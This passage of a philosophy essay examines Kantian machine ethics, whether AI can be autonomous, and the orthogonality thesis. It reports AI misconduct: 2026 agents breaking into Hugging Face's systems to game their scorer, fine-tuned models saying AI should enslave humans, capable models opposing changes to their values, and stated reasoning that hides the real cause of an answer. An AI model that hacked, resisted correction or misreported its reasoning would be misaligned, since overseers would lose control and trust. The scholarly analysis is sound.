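It is harder to say whether a machine's origin matters when nobody interferes with it afterwards. Suppose two robots have identical circuits and software. Engineers designed one to reach certain moral conclusions, and the other came together by accident in a scrapyard. In the same circumstances, they would reason and act in the same way. On Mele's historical theory, one could be autonomous while the other is not, just as the theory distinguishes Ann from Beth. Anyone who uses it to deny that the designed robot is autonomous has to accept that autonomy can depend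 on a past event that makes no difference to how either robot reasons.

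## Attempts to build a Kantian machine, and how language models compare

Engineers who want to give a machine Kant's kind of moral reasoning usually start with the universal-law test, because a computer could seemingly carry it out. Applying the test means supposing that everyone acts on a given maxim and checking for a contradiction. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) considers three ways to program the test, and each has a serious weakness.

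The simplest test checks only for consistency. The computer writes the maxim as a logical formula, replaces "I" with "everyone" and checks whether the result contradicts itself. But "everyone who needs money makes a lying promise" doesn't contradict itself. A contradiction appears only when we add that people stop believing promises that nobody keeps. *Deontological Machine Ethics* warns that a bare consistency test may be vacuous, because it would forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. For example, it would rule out opening a door in order to keep it shut, but people can see that contradiction without a computer.

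The second approach, commonsense practical reasoning, supplies the missing facts. It uses nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. For example, someone who hears a man shout "Fire!" concludes that there is a fire, then drops that conclusion on seeing that the man is an actor on a stage. The computer's judgment of a maxim is therefore only as reliable as the facts it has, and it can't determine whether the next fact would reverse that judgment. A Kantian could accept this, since the moral law would stay fixed and only its application would change. But someone would still have to give the computer an enormous amount of knowledge about how people behave.

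The third approach, coherency, treats moral thinking like the revision of beliefs. The machine keeps a set of maxims and accepts a new one if it fits the rest. This works badly if the initial maxims are bad. A machine that started with maxims for cheating customers could add maxims for hiding the evidence and reject honesty because it didn't fit. If people prevent this by supplying good maxims at the start, most of the machine's morality comes from those maxims.

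### Testing the reasons for an action

Hooker and Kim's version of the test, the generalization principle, requires an agent's reasons to be consistent with the assumption that everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. Lying because deceiving people is convenient fails the test, since nobody would be deceived if everyone did it. But the principle permits the lie that office workers in Amsterdam told the Nazi police to avoid giving away Anne Frank's family. They would still have achieved that purpose if everyone in their position lied and the police believed none of them.

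A machine could follow this principle by acting on if-then rules, where the "if" part of each rule states the reason for the action. Hooker and Kim imagine a self-driving ambulance. Under one of its rules, the ambulance uses its siren if a non-emergency patient needs to go from one particular place to another between 9 and 10 in the morning and the siren would save time. The designer has written a separate rule like this for every pair of places and every hour. Each rule passes the test, because it applies so rarely that other drivers wouldn't notice. Together, the rules amount to using the siren whenever it saves time, and if every ambulance did that, drivers would ignore sirens.

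Hooker and Kim answer that the rule under test must state the real reason in full generality. That is right, but identifying the real reason is the hardest step. It is even harder if a neural network controls the ambulance, because the rule is then "use the siren if the network outputs 'yes'". The designer would have to work out what would happen if every ambulance followed that network's output.

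### One maxim in a theorem prover

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, wrote the test in about 100 lines of code for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and can search for them. A maxim has three parts, M = (C, A, G), which means "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". The code then defines the test in four steps:

1. A person wills M if she does A whenever C holds.
2. M is effective if G comes about when she wills M and not otherwise.
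3. M is not universalisable if it stops being effective when everyone wills it.
4. If M is not universalisable, it is prohibited.

This is Christine Korsgaard's interpretation of Kant, in which a wrong maxim defeats its own purpose once everyone adopts it. The alternative is to look for maxims that would become impossible if everyone adopted them, but this misses many violent acts. Suppose a mother kills her crying children so that she can sleep. All mothers could do this, so the maxim isn't impossible. But it defeats its own purpose, because a woman who wants to sleep also wants to be alive, and in that world her own mother might have killed her as a baby.

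To judge lying, Singh defined a lie as something a person says knowing it is false, for a goal that requires somebody to believe it. Singh also assumed that if everyone says a particular false thing, nobody believes it. Isabelle derived from these that if everyone told the lie, nobody would believe it and its goal would fail, so lying is prohibited. When Singh changed the goal to one that doesn't require anybody to believe the falsehood, as in a joke, the system proved that the maxim was permissible.

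Changing the circumstances in a maxim can also change the verdict, with much less justification. Suppose a man's maxim is to lie for easy money whenever he is called John Doe. This maxim passes, because trust would survive if only the few people with that name lied. Singh acknowledges this limitation, which is a version of Anscombe's objection. One could rule that names are morally irrelevant, but the program would then need a general way to tell which circumstances are relevant.

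Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, avoids the problem by leaving circumstances out. In his example, Karli considers making a false promise to Jan so that she will have money to travel. His system replaces both names with variables:

∀a₁ [Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))]

In words, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. Karli can't escape the test by saying she would lie only to Jan, because Jan no longer appears in the formula. But a system that ignores circumstances can't distinguish crossing the road on a red light from crossing on a green one. A very narrow purpose might also let Karli escape the test, just as a narrow circumstance would. If she wants money for a stamp fair in Tonga, hardly anyone shares her purpose, so lenders would have little reason to stop trusting people. Olson leaves the problem of safely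 restoring context to future work.

One advantage of these programs is that Isabelle can list every fact a proof used, so a critic can see exactly what to dispute. Singh contrasts this with Delphi, a system that learned from people's moral judgements. An early version of Delphi said that the user should commit genocide if it made everyone happy. Isabelle also helped Singh discover that the formal test becomes inconsistent if it covers circular maxims, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". However, Singh, not Isabelle, decided what counts as a lie and what would happen if everyone told one, and a person who had worked out those two things would hardly need the proof.

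### A program built on Kant's theory of cognition

Richard Evans tried to automate an earlier stage, in which a mind makes sense of what it perceives. In Kim and Schönecker's collection, he describes the Apperception Engine, a program based on the *Critique of Pure Reason*. On his reading of Kant, making sense of a series of sensations means treating it as a representation of lasting objects whose properties change according to general laws.

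Suppose a sensor reports light, dark, light, dark. The Apperception Engine looks for a theory of what causes these readings, whereas another program might only learn to predict the next one. The theory might be that there is a lamp, that it still exists when it is off, and that it switches at every step. The theory must also satisfy conditions of unity that Evans takes from Kant, so that everything belongs to one connected world. These conditions rule out so many theories that the program can find one from very little data, and people can read the result. Evans hopes to combine neural networks' ability to handle noisy data with logic's better generalisation to new cases. He compares this to Kant's attempt to unite empiricism and rationalism.

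Compston (2024), reviewing the book, takes Evans to claim that Kant's theory could be the basis for an AI that is, in some essential respects, a person like us. The Engine shows only that a program can unify representations in roughly the way Kant described, which is relevant to the second of the five conditions for Kantian agency, unified self-consciousness. But a program can connect all its data without being aware that the data are its own. The Engine also has no ends to pursue, so the conditions about willing don't yet apply.

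### Following a rule and legislating it

Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023) object in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?* that a machine with the categorical imperative in its code only follows the law. A Kantian agent turns its own maxims into laws and chooses those laws over its inclinations. A machine has no inclinations to overcome, so they conclude that it has no will and therefore no autonomy. Powers had counted the lack of inclinations as an advantage, because a machine without temptations would always do what it concluded it ought to do.

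A being can be autonomous without temptation. Kant described a holy will, such as God's, which has no inclinations to resist and whose maxims necessarily agree with the laws of autonomy (4:439). But lacking temptation doesn't make a program autonomous, because a holy will also wills the good, and a program doesn't will anything merely by never breaking its rules.

Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, add that the categorical imperative becomes hypothetical when somebody programs it. The programmer includes it to achieve a goal, usually the happiness of users, so the machine acts in conformity with duty but never from duty. They confuse the programmer's reason for writing a rule with what the rule commands. Parents may teach a child not to lie because they want a quiet life, but the rule they teach isn't conditional on what they want.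 An if-then form doesn't make a rule hypothetical in Kant's sense either, since "If you have made a promise, keep it" applies whatever you want.

A better version of the objection is that these programs can't see why their rule is binding. Singh's system applies the universal-law test because the test is one of its axioms. If she had entered an axiom prohibiting everything that *is* universalisable, Isabelle would have derived the consequences just as reliably. A person who accepted such a principle could come to see that something was wrong with it. This objection doesn't depend on who wrote the axiom, so it avoids the problems with arguing that human design makes a machine heteronomous. But it doesn't show that every possible machine would have the same defect.

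### Whether practical reason needs feeling

Dieter Schönecker, also in Kim and Schönecker's collection, accepts that a computer could run the universal-law test but denies that it could have practical reason. His argument is roughly:

1. For beings who can be tempted, the moral law is a command.
2. They recognise that the command binds them through the feeling of respect.
3. There is something it is like to have a feeling.
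4. There is nothing it is like to be a computer.
5. So a computer can't understand that the moral law binds it, and has no practical reason.

He compares the computer to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black and white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Similarly, a computer might store every fact about duty and still lack what a person knows by feeling bound by it.

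The second step depends on a disputed reading of Kant. Schönecker quotes Kant's remark "What I immediately recognize as a law for me, I cognize with respect" (4:401n). He takes "with respect" to mean that we know the law by means of the feeling, but it could mean only that the feeling accompanies the knowledge. On the second reading, a machine without feelings would lack Kant's usual moral motive but could still know that the law applied to it. Hooker and Kim go further and deny that an autonomous machine needs feelings.

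Schönecker raises two problems with his own argument. First, a holy will acts morally without the feeling of respect, so practical reason doesn't always need that feeling. He replies that a holy being at least has a will, while computers have none, but admits that it is hard to say how such a will works. Second, if feelings evolved from unfeeling matter in animals, they could in principle arise in computers too. He thinks this very unlikely because a computer is primitive compared with even a single living cell, and he sees no more reason to attribute a mind to a computer than to a sewing machine. The sewing machine comparison is less persuasive for a network with billions of weights, though nobody has shown that such complexity produces feelings.

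### Whether it would be wrong to build one

In *A Challenge for Machine Ethics* (2009), the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that Kantians should not build a Kantian machine even if they could. Engineers who succeeded would have made a rational being with ends of its own in order to use it for their own ends, which Kant's ethics condemns. If they failed, the result would be a tool rather than a moral agent.

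Tonkens's objection applies to most of the reasons anyone is likely to have for building a Kantian machine, but perhaps not to all of them. Kant forbids treating someone *merely* as a means. Farmers have often had children partly because they needed help on the farm, and this was not wrong if they also cared for the children and let them leave. Kant thought that parents bring a child into the world without its consent and therefore owe it a life it can be content with (6:280–281). By analogy, people might be allowed to build a Kantian machine for a purpose if it could refuse that purpose, but few companies would pay for such a machine.

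### Language models and the five conditions

Developers don't build language models around the universal-law test, but the models can apply it when asked and can discuss reasons on almost any subject. The most detailed experiments on how they produce their answers date from 2025. Companies have since replaced the models tested, so newer ones may do better.

The first condition is that an agent acts on principles it represents to itself. A language model can easily state a maxim, but the maxim may not explain what the model does. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested something similar in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic researchers traced how an earlier Claude model added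 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

People also give false explanations of their own behaviour, and Kant thought that nobody could be sure of their real motives. But a maxim is general, so an agent with a maxim should apply it however someone words the question. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that larger models choose between pairs of outcomes more consistently, as if they had a stable ranking. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that the cultural values models express can change when only the format of the question changes. The evidence on whether models meet this condition is therefore mixed. They have some stable tendencies,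 but the reasons they give are an unreliable guide to those tendencies.

Unified self-consciousness is harder to test, because a model trained on human writing will produce the words "I think" whether or not it is aware of anything. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He added the pattern of activity for a concept to a model's network and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In another experiment, he put an irrelevant word such as "bread" into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident, but if he had also added the concept for that word to its earlier activity, it tended to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it.

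The model therefore seems, at least sometimes, to consult a record of its own earlier states when it decides whether a thought was its own. This is close to one function of Kant's "I think", though it doesn't show that the model is conscious. Kant also required a single thinker, and it isn't clear what that would be for a language model. Thousands of copies of a model may run at once. One copy can combine the facts that a shop shuts at five and that it is ten past five, but a copy in another conversation has no access to that reasoning. Schönecker suggests that combining thoughts may require only a control unit and no self. If so, even perfect reasoning within a conversation wouldn't establish that the second condition holds.

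The third condition is that the agent sets its own ends. Models constantly set smaller goals, such as fixing one bug before another, but these usually serve a task from a user. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Stefan Szeider (2025) gave agents running on six leading models a memory and let them continue without a task. Across 18 runs, some agents started projects, some investigated their own thinking and others speculated about their own nature. Some models did the same type of thing in every run.

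This shows that an agent can find itself something to do. The repetition doesn't prove that the agents had no ends, since a person with a free afternoon might also do what she always does. But for Kant, setting an end means choosing it as worth pursuing, not just doing whatever one's character or training makes most likely. A more direct test would be to give an agent good reasons to abandon a project it had chosen, and see whether it responds to the quality of the reasons or just to being told to stop.

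There is almost no evidence on whether language models meet the fourth condition, that the moral law itself can move the agent. Models refuse many harmful requests, but developers trained them to refuse, and a model might behave identically whether or not it cared about the reason. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. This suggests that its earlier good behaviour didn't rest on a firm grasp of why such things are wrong. But bad company can corrupt a person too, and Kant would say that the moral law can still move that person. Behavioural tests can't settle whether the law can move a human being, so they couldn't settle it for a machine either.

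The fifth and last condition is that the agent must act under the idea of freedom, treating its judgements as its own. In Lindsey's experiment, the model disowned a word that someone else had inserted into its output, as a juror would disown a verdict that came from a drug. When the concept was planted as well, the model accepted the word as its own. This is some evidence that a model can distinguish its own outputs from imposed ones. More evidence like this could support the claim that models meet the fifth condition on the practical reading of Kant, but no experiment could support it on the metaphysical reading, according to which experience cannot reveal freedom.

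### Agents that exceed their instructions

On several occasions in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised, most famously when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. These agents were autonomous in the engineer's sense, since they acted for long periods in ways nobody had told them to. Their independence is not evidence of autonomy in Kant's sense, which means giving oneself a law.

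If METR is right that these agents were mainly trying to learn how their scorer worked, their maxim might plausibly be "When someone is testing me, I will break into other people's computers to learn how to score well". If every test-taker acted on this, scores would measure skill at breaking into computers and nobody would rely on them. A high score would then no longer be worth having, so the maxim fails Korsgaard's version of the test. The agents' conduct looks like instrumental rationality, because they used unauthorised means to pursue an end that training had probably given them.

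Disobedience could be better evidence of Kantian autonomy if the agent had a different reason for it. Suppose a company tells an agent to send customers false invoices, and the agent refuses because the plan works only if most invoices are honest. An operator who recorded only whether agents obeyed couldn't distinguish this agent from the ones that broke into Hugging Face. To tell them apart, investigators would have to vary the circumstances. They could check whether the agent still refused when nobody was testing it, when lying would raise its score, and when the customers would never find out. If it passed all these checks, its refusal didn't depend on those particular incentives, though it might still be following a habit from training.

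## Whether greater intelligence brings moral reason

The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems found a clever way to pursue an end, but they seem not to have asked whether the end justified it. A more intelligent machine might ask, and might behave better as a result. Kant's philosophy appears to support this hope, because he thought that reason itself supplies the moral law. The argument is roughly:

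1. The moral law is a requirement of reason, so it holds for every rational being.
2. A sufficiently intelligent machine would recognise what reason requires.
3. A rational being that recognises a requirement of reason is moved to act on it.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent machine would act morally.

The second premise is about recognition and the third is about motivation, and either could be false while the other is true. A machine might excel at mathematics without ever recognizing the moral law, or write excellent essays on ethics without caring about anything in them.

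The conclusion is also stronger than anything Kant claimed about people. He thought we all recognise the moral law and feel respect for it, yet often break it because we want something else more. Greater intelligence would therefore have to provide the moral motive and also make it stronger than any competing motive.

Chalmers considers what would happen if intelligence went with rationality, and rationality with morality. An intelligence explosion would then bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would presumably be benign. But people would find it harder to control the values of later machines, which might reject the values of earlier ones as irrational. Chalmers also points out that intelligence and rationality may not always go together, and that Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. He sympathizes more with Hume, though he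 isn't certain.

### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

Hume rejected the third premise. He thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. Suppose a woman is about to eat a wild mushroom and learns that it is poisonous. She stops wanting it only because she already wanted to live. For Hume, learning that an action is wrong likewise changes what a person does only if they already care about doing right.

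Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends a similar claim about machines, the orthogonality thesis. According to this thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake). For example, a superintelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

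The thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs motivate by themselves. A machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them.

Bostrom can allow this because by "intelligence" he means roughly instrumental rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be superb at planning.

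The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises people who show that an intelligent machine could have hostile goals and then treat hostile AI as likely. Machines with bizarre goals could be possible but rare if the usual ways of building intelligent machines also tended to give them decent goals.

### Kant's most rational being

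Kant had already made Bostrom's main point in a note in *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (1793), where he wrote that a being can have reason that is unable to move its will through the moral law (6:26n). Even the most rational being in the world, he argued, might still need objects of desire to make it act. It could reason perfectly about how to get the greatest total satisfaction without ever suspecting that a moral law exists. He added that if the law were not given within us, no amount of clever reasoning would produce it.

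The being in Kant's note is much like Bostrom's paperclip maker. It doesn't recognize moral laws, so the question of whether they would motivate it never arises. The convergence argument therefore has the same fault as the one Sahu considers: "reason" changes meaning between the premises. The first premise is about the reason that gives moral laws, while the intelligence in the second could be skill at planning, which Kant thought a being could have to the highest degree without any idea of morality.

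This passage is hard to reconcile with the *Groundwork*, where Kant argues that every rational being with a will is bound by the moral law. One way to reconcile them is to suppose that having a will in that sense takes more than skill at planning. Either way, the note shows that, for Kant, making a machine better at planning would not be enough for it to recognise the moral law, but not that a machine could never do so.

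### Whether the case for AI risk uses two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that many people who fear superintelligence also confuse two kinds of intelligence. The usual argument assumes that people may well build a superintelligence they can't control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but hold that they are true of different kinds of intelligence. A machine that escaped our control would need general intelligence, like ours but greater. The second premise, known as the orthogonality thesis, is true of instrumental intelligence, which serves a goal without questioning it.

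A being with general intelligence can step back from what it is doing. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. People who fear such a machine assume that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", which already requires reasoning well beyond the game. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to then assume that it would never conclude "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

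Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider the second thought and reject it. Its only standard for judging whether another goal would be better is its goal of winning at Go. It would therefore ask whether changing that goal would lead to more wins, and the answer would usually be no. Bostrom's term for this reason to keep one's final goals is "goal-content integrity."

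A machine would usually keep its original goal, but there are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine orders a machine built to make paperclips to protect ecosystems instead. If the paperclip maker refuses, the stronger machine will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the stronger machine will preserve 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker changes its goal, but only because doing so leaves more paperclips in existence.

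Dung's simpler reply, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, is that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence could be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do, yet have no desire to do it. Müller and Cannon had considered this possibility but thought it needed its own defence.

Dung's reply answers the charge of ambiguity, since a machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and still keep them. But Dung's reply and Häggström's both assume that the machine has a definite final goal by which it judges everything else. Häggström admits that his version is slightly circular, because part of the dispute is whether a superintelligence could have such a stable goal.

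He also argues that intelligence would guarantee morality only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. These conditions correspond closely to the first three steps of the Kantian argument, and philosophers disagree about all of them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. If these opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks that people who accept moral truths are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the share smaller.

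Even internalism would offer little protection. If a machine declared that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strict internalist would say it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, because it wasn't moved to refrain from it. Dung points out that this is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it wouldn't stop the machine. A Kantian could similarly say that the machine never truly recognised the moral law, but the machine would still have failed, through a lack of recognition rather than motivation.

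Even if intelligence guaranteed morality, people might not be safe. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion in *Superintelligence* that if the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a moral superintelligence would have strong reasons to convert all the matter within reach, including us, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) adds that machines designed to be friendly might one day discover a higher purpose and reluctantly set us aside. Kant's moral law would forbid using people merely as material, so the danger depends on which morality the machines discovered.

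### Petersen's argument from complex goals

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, challenges the assumption that a machine would start with a definite final goal. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips too small to hold paper, clips so flimsy that they would snap, or clips that nobody is left to use. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out for itself what its goal was.

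This seems impossible at first. To learn that one final goal is better than another, the machine needs a standard, and that standard would then be its real final goal. Petersen replies that the standard could be coherence, which means making its beliefs and possible goals fit together as well as possible. He thinks this is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. People seem to do something similar when they work out what they really want from life. The rest of his argument goes roughly as follows:

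1. A coherent agent has to make plans that its future self will carry out, so its goals must fit together over time.
2. Software can be copied, merged and rewritten, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a descendant that inherits its goals.
3. The same is true of the past. The machine inherited its goal from its designers, so it should interpret the goal in the light of what they wanted.
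4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and those of other people either.
5. So the machine would try to form a coherent goal out of everyone's goals, which is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

Parfit's Tuesday example supports the first step. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and so books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her preferences before Tuesday conflict with her preferences on the day, so she is not a good example of someone who plans well.

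The third step is much weaker. A machine could know exactly what its designers wanted and treat this as merely a fact about its history. People understand that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that led to more offspring, but they don't conclude they ought to have as many children as possible. The last step has a similar problem, because coherence doesn't determine how much weight each person's goals should get. A machine that gave nearly all the weight to one person could be perfectly coherent. The philosopher Allan Gibbard made this kind of objection to Korsgaard's view that consistent agency leads to morality. He suggested there could be a coherent Caligula, who consistently aims to maximise suffering.

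Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He also admits that his argument may not cover a machine with a simple goal, such as making objects of one exact shape, size and alloy. In *Machines learning values* (2020), he still lists how a system could learn its final values as a problem that needs solving.

His argument does show that there are possibilities between orthogonality and complete convergence. Häggström, following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures a machine's goal as a point that moves as the machine reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, and always ends at the same place if intelligence guarantees morality. There could also be a limited number of resting places, some good for people and some terrible. Designers would then need to start the machine's goal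 close enough to a good one.

### What more capable models value

Skill and goals seem to be independent in existing AI systems. Dung points out that developers can use reinforcement learning to make a system good at maximising almost any score, however pointless. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles forever because this earned more points than playing properly. But a superintelligence would need a much wider range of skills, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn all of them by maximising an arbitrary score.

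However, *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues, found that larger language models choose between outcomes more consistently and that more capable models have more similar preferences. If different companies' models come to agree as they improve, perhaps they are all discovering what reason requires.

The preferences they share are not always reasonable, however. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that a life in Pakistan was worth more than one in China, and a life in China more than one in the United States. Such a ranking can be consistent, but it is hard to see how a principle that holds for every rational being could produce it. More capable models were also more opposed to having their values changed, which fits Bostrom's prediction about goal-content integrity better than the hope that intelligence makes an agent willing to correct itself.

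Greater capability doesn't always bring consistency either. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues measured how much of a model's error was random, like an archer's scattered shots, and how much was systematic, like shots that all land to the left. The longer models reasoned, the more random their errors became, and in several experiments larger models' errors were more random than smaller models'. These were mostly errors on tasks rather than moral choices, but a system that makes such erratic mistakes may not be pursuing any stable goal.

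Agreement between models is hard to interpret, mainly because people trained them all on much of the same human writing and chose the graders. A more capable model learns more from that writing and is better at working out what graders reward, so its values could become more like those of other models even if reason played no part.

Models also agree about things that reason leaves open. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Models also share mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger, more accurate models were especially similar, even when different companies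 had built them. Agreement among models therefore doesn't by itself show that reason requires what they agree on.

A better experiment would train copies of one model to have different values, make every copy more capable using only mathematics and games, and then check whether their values moved closer together. If they did, the graders couldn't be the reason, but the human books about right and wrong that all the copies had read still could be. Ruling that out would take a system that, like AlphaZero, had never learned from human writing, though researchers couldn't simply ask it for its reasons.
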